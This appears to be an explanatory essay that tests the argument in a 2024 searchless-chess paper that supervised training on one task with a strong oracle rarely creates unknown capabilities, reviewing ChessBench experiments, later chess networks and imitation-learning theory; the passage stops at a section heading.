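# Does supervised training on a single task with a strong oracle limit unknown capabilities?

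## The argument and its premises

Supervised learning trains a computer model on examples paired with correct answers, which someone or something has to supply. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that this dependence has a safety benefit. They reasoned that if a model learns a single task from a source that can already do it well, the model will probably not become much better than the source, so the training is unlikely to produce abilities that nobody knew about. They thought such abilities were more likely to arise from self-play, reinforcement learning and meta-learning.

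The group had trained a model to play chess, and their procedure is a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary.

### Learning from an oracle

Chess programs, or engines, traditionally have two parts. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes them as a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design, and so does Stockfish. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could learn to play well from the judgements of Stockfish, then the strongest publicly available engine, while doing no explicit search itself.

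Their raw material was ten million games from the website Lichess. For each position in these games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and returned a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The group converted a score of c centipawns into an estimated percentage chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

A level position (c = 0) converts to 50%, a one-pawn advantage to about 59%, and a three-pawn advantage to about 75%. When such a percentage is assigned to a move in a particular position, it is called an action-value, an estimate of how well things will turn out if the player makes that move. The group then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The label for each example, meaning the answer the model should give, is the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate.

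An oracle is whatever supplies the labels, in this case the program Stockfish. It can also be a person or a measurement of the world, such as the rainfall a gauge records the day after a forecast. The student is the model that trains on the labels.

Given a position and a move, the student assigns a probability to each of the 128 bins. A loss measures how badly this prediction misses the label. A common choice is the log-loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the student gave to the correct bin. The log-loss is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 4.6 when P is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over about 15 billion labelled examples. To choose a move, the student estimates the action-value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

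The loss measures how far the student's evaluation is from Stockfish's, not who would win the game. Where Stockfish evaluates a position wrongly, the student gets a lower loss by repeating the error. This is the intuition behind the claim that a student will not do the task much better than its oracle, which we can call the ceiling.

Ruoss and colleagues also used this set-up with a different label, training students to predict only the move that Stockfish rated best, a method known as behaviour cloning. Both versions are cases of distillation, in which a student trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger or slower, system. In both, the student is meant to answer well on positions that were not among its training examples. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, describe supervised learning as learning from the labelled examples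 of a knowledgeable external supervisor, with this kind of generalisation as its aim.

### Three other ways of training

In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward, without being told which action was right. Training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. A chess learner might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, perhaps forty moves after the choice that decided the game. RL needs an external source of reward, often a verifier, which scores an attempt without having to produce a good one itself. For example, a few lines of code can recognise checkmate without being able to play chess well.

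In self-play, a system learns from games against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as learning from interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The best-known chess example is AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game. It began with random moves, and each finished game was scored under the rules as a loss, a draw or a win. This process can still be seen as having an oracle. *Chessformer* (2026) describes AlphaZero-style training as a loop in which the model, with search added, keeps generating strong oracles, whose play is then distilled back into the model. Unlike Stockfish when it serves as the oracle, these oracles improve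 as the student does.

Ordinary training fits a model to one task, whereas meta-learning, as *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) defines it, trains a learner to generalise across a distribution of tasks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) draws a task at random, draws data from that task, trains on the log-loss, and repeats. This requires a large outside supply of tasks. For chess, a developer might label positions from hundreds of variants, hoping the model will learn an unfamiliar variant from a handful of games. If it does so from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, that is in-context learning.

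These categories overlap. AlphaZero uses both self-play and RL, and a developer can apply meta-learning to labels from an oracle, with the same loss used to train the chess student.

### The impact statement

Ruoss and colleagues presented the final version of their work, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), at NeurIPS. The safety argument is the last sentence of the paper's three-sentence impact statement, which considers the work's possible effects on society. They write that supervised training on a single task needs a strong oracle to begin with and is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", so it has very little potential to "rapidly introduce substantial unknown capabilities". They consider this an advantage over other forms of training, such as self-play, RL and meta-learning.

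The two sentences before it contain separate reassurances, that chess is a closed domain with limited impact on the real world and that machines have surpassed people at chess for decades. Both are reasonable for a chess model, but they apply equally to AlphaZero, which learned by self-play. Only the claim about the method distinguishes between ways of training, and only it could carry over to a task outside board games.

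Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim to supervised training on one task with a strong oracle, and do not claim that supervised learning is safe in general. They open the statement by conceding that large-scale training of transformers (the neural-network design behind their chess model and most language models) will have significant consequences for society in the near future. They include both supervised and self-supervised training, in which the labels come from the data themselves, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text.

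In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. They saw this as a drawback and a reason to let a program learn from its own experience, which could in principle take it past human ability. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues described the same limit as an advantage of supervised training.

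### Four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, because a single sentence leaves much unstated. Ruoss and colleagues explicitly state only the first two premises.

1. Supervised training needs an oracle that can already do the task.
2. The student is unlikely to do the task much better than its oracle.
3. Training on one task gives the student few abilities outside that task.
4. What an existing oracle can do is already known.

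Conclusion: supervised training on a single task is unlikely to introduce substantial unknown capabilities rapidly.

Premise 3 is implicit in the words "single task". Ruoss and colleagues list meta-learning among the methods with which they contrast their own, although meta-learning can also use an oracle and a supervised loss. If the oracle and the ceiling were enough to support the conclusion, that form of meta-learning would be as reassuring as the chess model. The obvious difference is the number of tasks, so the argument must partly depend on the narrowness of the training.

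Premise 4 is only implicit in the statement, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If Stockfish had a strength that nobody had noticed, a student could copy it and surprise everyone while staying below the ceiling. The premise is easy to accept for chess because strong engines have played in public for decades and people have studied their games closely. It may be harder to accept for an oracle that is itself a large and poorly understood model.

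### Height and breadth

An unknown capability is an ability of a trained model that its developers neither aimed for nor expected, and that no earlier system was known to have. It can be a surprise in height, where the model does the trained task better than its oracle (for example, a chess student that regularly beats Stockfish), or a surprise in breadth, where the model acquires abilities outside that task (for example, a chess student that can write software). Premise 2 concerns only height. The actual student played chess well below its oracle's level, but this alone doesn't tell us what else it learned.

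Where "outside the task" begins is debatable. Fischer random chess uses the usual board and pieces but shuffles the back rank at the start, and a small version of the group's model played it far worse than ordinary chess.

| Premise | What it rules out | In the chess example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An oracle must already exist | Use of the method on a task that nothing can yet do | Labelling positions before any player or engine could judge them |
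| 2. The student stays near or below its oracle | A large surprise in height | A student that beats Stockfish heavily |
| 3. One task gives few outside abilities | A surprise in breadth | A chess student that can also write software |
| 4. The oracle's abilities are known | A surprise copied from the oracle | An unnoticed strength of Stockfish that first comes to light in the student |

Unknown capabilities differ from emergent abilities, a term from research on large language models, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual definition, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Whether an ability is emergent therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone expected it. In the work of Ruoss and colleagues, strong chess play appeared only with enough data and a large enough network, so it was arguably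 emergent, but it was also what they were training for. Conversely, an ability that models of every size have but nobody has thought to test for would be unknown without being emergent.

Still, the concern about both comes from the same observation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that a model's loss may keep improving predictably as developers put more into training, while the particular abilities it acquires remain highly unpredictable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives exploiting software vulnerabilities and manipulating people as examples of hazardous abilities that might arise without warning. The argument relies on Premise 3 to rule out such abilities.

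### A claim about likelihood

In the NeurIPS checklist, Ruoss and colleagues answered that their paper has no theoretical results or proofs. The wording of their impact statement is consistent with that answer. They call outperforming the oracle "unlikely" rather than impossible, and they claim only that the method has little potential to introduce "substantial" capabilities "rapidly".

Premise 1 is a precondition, since training cannot start without an oracle. Let ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ be the probabilities that Premises 2, 3 and 4 fail in a given case. If all the premises hold, no substantial unknown capability appears, so the probability that one does appear is at most ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄, whether or not the failures are independent. With an invented figure of 5% for each, the bound is 15%. Ruoss and colleagues do not estimate these probabilities, and their chess experiment bears mostly on ε₂. Even with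 strong evidence for the ceiling, the bound is at least as large as the remaining doubt about breadth and the oracle.

The word "rapidly" is there because the oracle has to exist before the student, so people have normally had some time to get used to what the oracle can do. Self-play doesn't give them that time. AlphaZero went from random moves to outperforming Stockfish in four hours of training.

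"Substantial" is harder to define, and so is "significantly" in the claim about outperforming the oracle, because Ruoss and colleagues set no threshold for either. For chess, a threshold could be set in Elo, a rating of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76% (a win counts as one point and a draw as half). A student rated 20 points above its oracle would have an expected score of about 53% against it, which hardly seems enough to refute Premise 2. At 400 points above, the expected score is about 91%, and the premise would be difficult to defend in that case. A critic and a defender of the argument would have to agree beforehand on a margin between the two. For tasks without a rating scale, they would first have to agree on how to measure it.

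## The chess experiment behind the argument

Ruoss and colleagues ran the experiment to find out how closely a network without search could approximate Stockfish, not to test their safety argument. But they entered the students and the oracle in the same tournament, so their results provide some evidence on Premise 2. Later work on searchless chess adds to that evidence.

### Building ChessBench

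The group made a dataset, ChessBench, for the purpose. The ten million Lichess games, all from February 2023, yielded about 530 million different positions. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so labelling every move with Stockfish 16 produced 15.3 billion action-values. The evaluations would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, if run one after another.

Ruoss and colleagues trained three transformers on these labels, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters (weights). Training made about 2.7 passes through the data for each model. During play, an ordinary chess program supplies the legal moves for the trained model to evaluate.

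One main test used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, positions in which one sequence of moves is known to be best. The student had to find every move in the sequence. Only 1.33% of the starting positions also appear in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain a high score. The other was a tournament in which every pair of agents played 400 games.

| Agent | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per position |
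|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |
| Student, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% | 32 ms |
| Student, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the oracle) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network without search | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| AlphaZero, value network without search | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |

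### The student against its oracle

The largest student finished 412 points below the oracle, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5% against it. It came closer on puzzles, failing 4.6% of them compared with 0.2% for the oracle. Its clear advantage was speed, since it needed about one twenty-seventh of the oracle's time per position.

The oracle is weaker than Stockfish at its best because it labeled the data by spending 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. When Stockfish could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves in a position, its rating was 224 points higher. The ceiling in Premise 2 is therefore the oracle's rating of about 2711, and a student could beat the oracle by 200 points without playing better than an engine anyone could already download. Such a student would count against Premise 2, but its strength would hardly be a new capability.

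Ruoss and colleagues also asked players of National Master strength and above to review the largest student's games. The reviewers found its style more aggressive than Stockfish's, with frequent sacrifices that were not always sound. In one game it gave up a rook for a knight when Stockfish rated another move much higher. The reviewers agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the student's evaluation also matched Stockfish's.

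They nevertheless thought the student would be very useful for preparing openings. Professionals now look for slightly inferior moves that set an opponent difficult problems, and the student tends to favour such moves. The developers had not aimed for this modest ability, which appeared in a student much weaker than its oracle.

### Why the rating depends on the opponents

The experiment is best known for the student's rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. The student's rating against bots on the same site was 2299.

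The student's higher rating, 2895, does not show that it had overtaken the oracle, whose Lichess rating was 2713. The oracle earned that rating in the pool dominated by bots, where the student was 414 points behind it, nearly the same gap as in the tournament.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three hypotheses for the difference between the student's two ratings. The first concerns forced checkmates, which Stockfish reports as a number of moves. The group converted all of them to a 100% chance of winning, so the student's training doesn't favor a mate in three over a mate in five, and the student can switch between winning plans without completing any. Human opponents tend to resign in such positions, but bots play on and sometimes draw or even win.

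Their second hypothesis is that the ratings are on different scales, since most people on Lichess rarely play bots. The third is that the student makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more severely than people do. The reviewers' comments support this one, as a single tactical blunder could explain most of the losses to bots. No experiment distinguishes between the three, and all may be partly right.

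On Lichess, when the student rated each of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. This was meant to stop the drifting, but it means the oracle itself finished some of the won games.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling these networks "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has evaluated the networks at classical time controls. This dispute matters little for Premise 2, which compares a student with its oracle. The student was rated about 400 points lower wherever the two faced similar opponents.

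### Giving the oracle more time

A student can fall short of its oracle for reasons other than a ceiling. If label quality were the main limit, labels from a stronger oracle should produce a stronger student. One of the group's smaller experiments bears on this, although they ran it to choose a setting for the main dataset.

Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish label the positions from one million games four times, each with a different time limit per move, and trained a 9-million-parameter student on each set of labels. They then gave all four students the same 1,000 puzzles.

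| Oracle's time per move | Student's puzzle score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 84.0% |
| 0.1 s | 85.4% |
| 0.2 s | 84.3% |
| 0.5 s | 83.3% |

Ten times as much thinking time made no clear difference to the puzzle scores. With 1,000 puzzles, each score has a random error of about two percentage points, so the small rise and fall in the table is probably due to chance.

This result has limitations. At 50 milliseconds per move, the oracle already solves 99.8% of puzzles, so extra time could hardly improve its answers on positions like these. A slower oracle might still give better labels in quiet positions, where the differences between moves are small. The group also did not report how well the four students played whole games, and puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong chess network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle score rose from 93.9%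 to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo.

A better oracle can also be harder to learn from. In experiments with language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer match the teacher's outputs. In the chess test, a similar loss might have cancelled out a gain from more accurate labels. The student's capacity would still be the limit, but it would be wrong to conclude that the oracle's strength has no effect.

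Other experiments support the view that the student's own limitations held it back, because changes to the student made a large difference while the oracle stayed the same:

- **Size.** Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo. Doubling the size again added only 40, with a margin of error of about 15 points on each of the two ratings.
- **Data.** When Ruoss and colleagues let common positions appear as often as they do in real games, instead of once each, a small student's puzzle score dropped from 83.3% to 49.9%.
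- **Architecture.** A convolutional network, an older design that the group did not tune much, solved 17.3% of the puzzles where a transformer solved 83.3%.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, changed the training task instead. They also used Stockfish 16 at 50 milliseconds per move as the oracle, but their student, DiffuSearch, learns to predict the next few moves and positions as well as the move to play now. It starts with the whole sequence blanked out and fills it in over 20 steps. With 100,000 games and about 7 million parameters, it reached 1995 Elo in their tournament, while a student trained on action-values from the same number of games reached 1521. Changing how the student learned from the same oracle thus added 474 points, but DiffuSearch was still almost 700 points below the oracle's 2689.

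The results are therefore consistent with Premise 2, but the student was 400 points below the ceiling, so they cannot show whether the ceiling would stop it. A better test would weaken the oracle, for example by limiting Stockfish to looking one or two moves ahead, and train a large student on the result. If the student stopped improving at about the oracle's level, despite having data and capacity to spare, that would be much stronger evidence for the premise.

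### Networks from self-play

The impact statement contrasts supervised training with self-play, and the tournament included networks of both kinds. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that recreates AlphaZero's method. Both engines normally combine search with a network that outputs a policy, which suggests moves, and a value, which estimates the likely result. Ruoss and colleagues also ran them without search, using the value network to compare the positions after each legal move.

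Run this way, Leela's value network was rated 2418, 119 points above the largest student, and AlphaZero's was rated 1992, 307 points below it. The ratings of these two self-play networks are further apart than either is from the student's, so the training method alone does not determine the rating.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a clean comparison of methods. Leela and AlphaZero receive the full history of the game, which helps them avoid draws by repetition, whereas the student receives little more than the current board. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and was trained on 44 million games. Leela's contributors have spent years adapting their networks to chess to increase their playing strength, while the ChessBench students use a fairly standard transformer. Chess engines are also built to combine their networks with search, so a network's estimates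 may not be ideal for playing without it. The tournament did not isolate the effect of self-play, which would require keeping the architecture, inputs, data and computing budget the same and changing only the source of the training signal.

### Stronger searchless networks

In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's developers tested their networks without search on 1,000 difficult puzzles and compared the results with the published scores of the ChessBench students. Their latest networks did significantly better than the 270-million-parameter student.

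Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) described a design called the Chessformer. (The similarly named ChessFormer is a separate model that was trained on the games of weak human players.) A standard transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input influences the others, and many versions favour parts that are close together. That suits text better than chess, where a bishop can attack from the opposite corner of the board. The Chessformer treats each square as a unit and learns how every pair of squares is related.

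Their largest network played 1,000 games against the biggest ChessBench student. With the student's rating fixed at 2299, the network was rated 2385 when it compared the positions each possible move would lead to, and 2347 when it played its policy's first choice. The second method used about one thirtieth of the student's computation.

The 2026 *Chessformer* paper extended the design. Its 191-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2466 on a scale with the same anchor and scored 97.2% on the puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the ChessBench student in the same test. Some of the improvement comes from how the network represents the board. In a controlled comparison of small networks, the paper's method added 83 Elo over the simplest alternative.

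These networks complicate the contrast in the impact statement. They come from a self-play project, but their developers trained them by supervised learning on one task, not by self-play. The training data was a fixed collection of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search, and the new network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. The strong oracle in this case is therefore a product of self-play.

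These student models also appear to be weaker than their oracle. The search that produced the stored games examined 600 positions per move. Nobody has published a rating for that oracle on the same scale, but an older Leela network with a somewhat shorter search scored 2858 in the ChessBench tournament. If that score is a fair guide to the oracle's strength, the best searchless Chessformer is also about 400 points below the system it learned from.

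Monroe and Chalmers also show how much the choice of oracle can matter. In one tournament game, Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, a setup that the stronger side cannot break through. Their network rated the position a probable draw and found the only move that kept the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored its own advantage at seven pawns. Training on Stockfish's scores would reward a student for repeating that mistake. A student trained on a different oracle can avoid it, and so can surpass Stockfish in such positions without surpassing its own oracle.

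Miłosz and colleagues took a Chessformer released by the Leela project and trained it further through self-play, using reinforcement learning without any search. After 2,000 training steps, its score on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to as much as 94.9%. The largest gain in playing strength was about 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8, and is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of many configurations. The run was short and began from a strong student, and the most successful versions penalised the network for moving far from its original play. The experiment shows that adding self-play doesn't automatically produce a jump in ability, but it provides little evidence about a long run from scratch.

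### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

These results all concern height. A few experiments are also relevant to breadth because they test students on positions and rules that they did not see in training.

The 9-million-parameter student model of Ruoss and colleagues had a Lichess rating of 2054 at ordinary chess but 1539 at Fischer random chess (Chess960), which shuffles the pieces on the back rank.

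To look for an explanation inside the largest student, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes. These are simple classifiers that detect from the network's internal activity whether a position illustrates a concept such as control of the centre. Probes trained on ordinary positions were less accurate on Chess960 positions. For a knight outpost (a knight on a secure advanced square), the accuracy of one type of probe fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the student relies on memorised patterns. That may be right, but the probes had also learned only from ordinary positions, so part of the drop could be due to the probes rather than the student.

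Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the most extensive tests, reported in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a new 270-million-parameter student on ChessBench by behaviour cloning, after removing every position with a set of pieces that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as three white queens. Unlike the students in the original tournament, this one had to produce legal moves without help.

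| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The student had learned the rules well enough to apply them to boards unlike any in its training data, but its ability to choose the best legal move transferred much less well. The low agreement on Chess960 starting positions is partly misleading, because many opening moves are about equally good. The decline is clearer in full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, where the student finished third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960.

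On Lichess, however, the same student was rated 1550 at ordinary chess and 1571 at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffled start hurts human opponents too, because they also rely on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way in both games. This would fit the steep drop that Ruoss and colleagues saw, because their student played bots.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the student on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The student had never trained on a game with this objective, yet about 96% of its moves were legal. Playing Black, it won 76 of 250 games against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants. Of the abilities tested, playing Horde was the furthest from the trained task, but the student was weak at it. It finished last in the Horde tournament, and its Lichess rating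 of 1178 placed it above only 8.4% of the variant's players.

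## What the labels allow the student to reach

The chess students finished about 400 points below Stockfish, so we cannot tell from their results where a better student would have stopped improving. But we can work out mathematically what a student would do if it had unlimited data and capacity and reached the lowest possible loss. This depends on whether the labels record the oracle's actions, its estimates of value, or facts about the world.

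### Copied actions

Suppose that in a certain position the oracle plays move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time. A behaviour-cloning student gives the two moves probabilities q(A) and q(B). Over many examples its average log-loss, known as the cross-entropy, is

−0.7 log q(A) − 0.3 log q(B)

The loss is 0.611 if the student also gives A 70% and B 30%. It rises to 0.693 for a student that splits evenly and to 0.765 for one that gives A 90%. If A is the better move, the third student plays better than the oracle but has the highest loss of the three.

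The same holds for any number of moves. If p(a) is the oracle's probability of playing move a, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The first part depends only on the oracle, so training cannot change it. The second part is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. It follows that Σ p(a) log [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σ p(a) [q(a)/p(a) − 1] = Σ q(a) − Σ p(a) = 0, and the second part is the negative of the first sum. It is zero only when q equals p everywhere. The student with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the oracle's distribution exactly, including how often the oracle makes each mistake.

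When there is one oracle, the ceiling follows at once, since a perfect copy plays as well as the original. With several experts it takes one more step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts, f₁ to f_k, and assume that an expert picked uniformly at random labels each input. The student with the lowest cross-entropy then reproduces the average of the experts' distributions. If r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to input x, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns, the student's average reward is

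R(student) = E_x Σ_y [(1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)] r(x, y) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

This is their Proposition 1. It holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the experts' distributions averages their rewards. For example, three experts who earn 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 produce a student that earns 0.5. The student matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

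The proof assumes that the student samples answers from its learned distribution. It does not cover a student that always gives its most probable answer, and Zhang and colleagues show when such a student can beat every expert. They also note that the result may fail if the experts don't label all inputs equally often. If an endgame specialist supplied most of the endgame labels and an opening specialist most of the opening labels, the student could acquire both strengths.

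Less obviously, the proposition applies only when each answer is scored separately, on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a task takes two moves and scores 1 only if both are right. One expert always gets the first move right and the second wrong, and the other does the reverse, so both score 0. A student that picks one of the experts at random for each move gets half its moves right on average, as each expert does, but it gets both right a quarter of the time, so its average score is 0.25.

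Ruoss and colleagues had only one oracle, so none of these complications affects a perfect copy of it. The ceiling also fits how people in the field usually think of imitation. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that people are often confused about how an imitator could outperform its expert, and answer that it generally isn't meant to. They do list other advantages, including that when the expert is a slow algorithm, the student may be fast enough to handle far larger problems than the expert could in practice. That would be a gain in ability even if each decision were no better, but a comparison of decision quality alone, like the one in Premise 2, would not measure it.

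### Why copies usually fall short

Real students make errors, and in a long task one error can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the assumption in ordinary supervised learning that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. A student's actions change its future inputs, so after a mistake it may reach a situation that the oracle would never have got into and for which the student has no labels.

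Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's average error rate in the situations that the oracle meets. Then

cost(student) ≤ cost(oracle) + T²ε

The probability that the student ever departs from the oracle's path is at most Tε. Once it departs, it can at worst incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

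With an error rate of 1% and 40 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.4 mistakes on average, while the bound allows an extra cost of 16 because it grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which the student trains with the correct previous answer as its input but later has to use its own previous answer. Their formula for that case gives about 6.4 mistakes in 40 steps.

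Errors do less damage when the oracle could recover from them. Suppose a wrong action worsens the final result by at most u if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards, and the student errs at rate ε in the situations it meets itself. Over T steps, the student's expected result is then at most uTε worse than the oracle's. To reduce ε, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the student act, has the oracle label the situations the student reaches, and retrains the student with these labels added to the data. ChessBench happens to provide some of the same protection, because its positions come from human games and include many that Stockfish would never reach in its own play. But in chess u can be as large as the difference between winning and losing, because a single blunder can lose the game.

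Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later studied behaviour cloning with the log-loss in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They proved that if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the shortfall need grow only linearly with the length of the task, rather than quadratically. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, as in chess, where a game is worth at most one point, their bound does not depend on the task's length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse, relative to the expert, when the task was longer.

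Those guarantees require that one set of rules serve for every step and that some setting of the student's weights reproduce the expert exactly. The second condition is doubtful for a network that has to imitate, without searching, an engine that searches. For robots, errors can also grow much faster than quadratically with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that growth is at most quadratic when the student chooses from a limited set of actions, but can be exponential in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the growth can be as fast as 2^H for a task of H steps. These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the walking-robot result of Foster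 and colleagues.

Compounding errors explain why students tend to end up below their oracles, and the T²ε bound limits how far below. The argument behind that bound also limits how far above its oracle a student can end up, because the two act identically until they first disagree. In a chess game worth at most one point, the student's expected score against any given opponent can be at most Tε above or below the oracle's. A student that disagreed with its oracle on one move in a thousand could gain at most 0.04 points over 40 moves.

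Real chess students don't copy the oracle nearly that closely. In one of the smaller ChessBench experiments, the behaviour-cloning student chose Stockfish's move 56.7% of the time. At that rate the limit is above one point, so it rules out nothing. Many of the disagreements were presumably between moves of nearly equal value. Still, the theorem gives a firm limit only for an almost perfect copy. For a looser copy, it is plausible that most disagreements with a strong oracle are mistakes, but this expectation is based on the oracle's strength and doesn't follow from the theorem.

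### Labelled values

An oracle can be good at playing from positions it never chooses to enter. Suppose it always chooses Left over Right. If it then plays in its usual way, its expected score is 0.5 after Left but would be 0.7 after Right. A chess player might make this mistake by always avoiding queen exchanges despite being good at the endgames that follow.

A student that copies the oracle's actions learns to choose Left and scores 0.5. Suppose the labels are instead action-values, 0.5 for Left and 0.7 for Right. A student that learns both values and picks the action with the larger one will choose Right. If it then plays as the oracle would, it scores 0.7 and beats the oracle, despite having trained only on the oracle's accurate labels.

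The general result is the policy improvement theorem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let V(s) be the oracle's expected score from situation s, and let Q(s, a) be its expected score if it takes action a first and then follows its usual policy. Sutton and Barto state in *Reinforcement Learning* that switching to action a in situation s is better exactly when Q(s, a) > V(s). By the theorem, a student that picks the action with the highest Q in every situation does at least as well as the oracle from every starting point.

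The proof goes one step at a time. Picking the highest-valued action once and then handing control back to the oracle cannot lower the expected score, because the oracle's action was one of the options. The same is true at the next step, so picking the highest-valued action twice is at least as good as picking it once, and so on to the end of the task.

Small improvements over an oracle can add up. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) uses a lemma stating that the student's total gain is the sum of its one-step gains in the situations it visits. If an oracle scored 50% against some opponent, and a student gained an average of half a percentage point on each of 40 moves, the student would score 70%, an improvement of about 147 Elo.

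Cheng and colleagues also study the case of several oracles, and their result is almost the reverse of Proposition 1. Their student values each situation at the highest value any oracle assigns to it, then chooses the action that looks best by that measure. With perfect knowledge of the values and of how the task works, this student does at least as well as every oracle from every starting point. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, which scores each answer separately on a fixed set of inputs, a student that samples from copied actions only gets the average of its oracles' scores.

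Value labels from a fixed oracle describe how the game goes if the oracle plays the rest of it, so they are out of date once the student has adopted a better policy. Improving again requires values for the new policy, which have to come from letting it play or from searching. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compared methods that learn from a fixed record of another policy's behaviour, and found that a single step of improvement often outperformed more complicated methods that repeat the step on the same data. The repeated versions can do better when the data set is large and covers most situations and actions.

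Inaccurate values are also a problem, because a student that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. In the example above, a student that put Left at 0.62 and Right at 0.58 would choose Left and gain nothing. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) proves that in some tasks, values that are wrong by only ε leave the student short of the best possible play by an amount on the order of εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 99.

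### Three kinds of label in ChessBench

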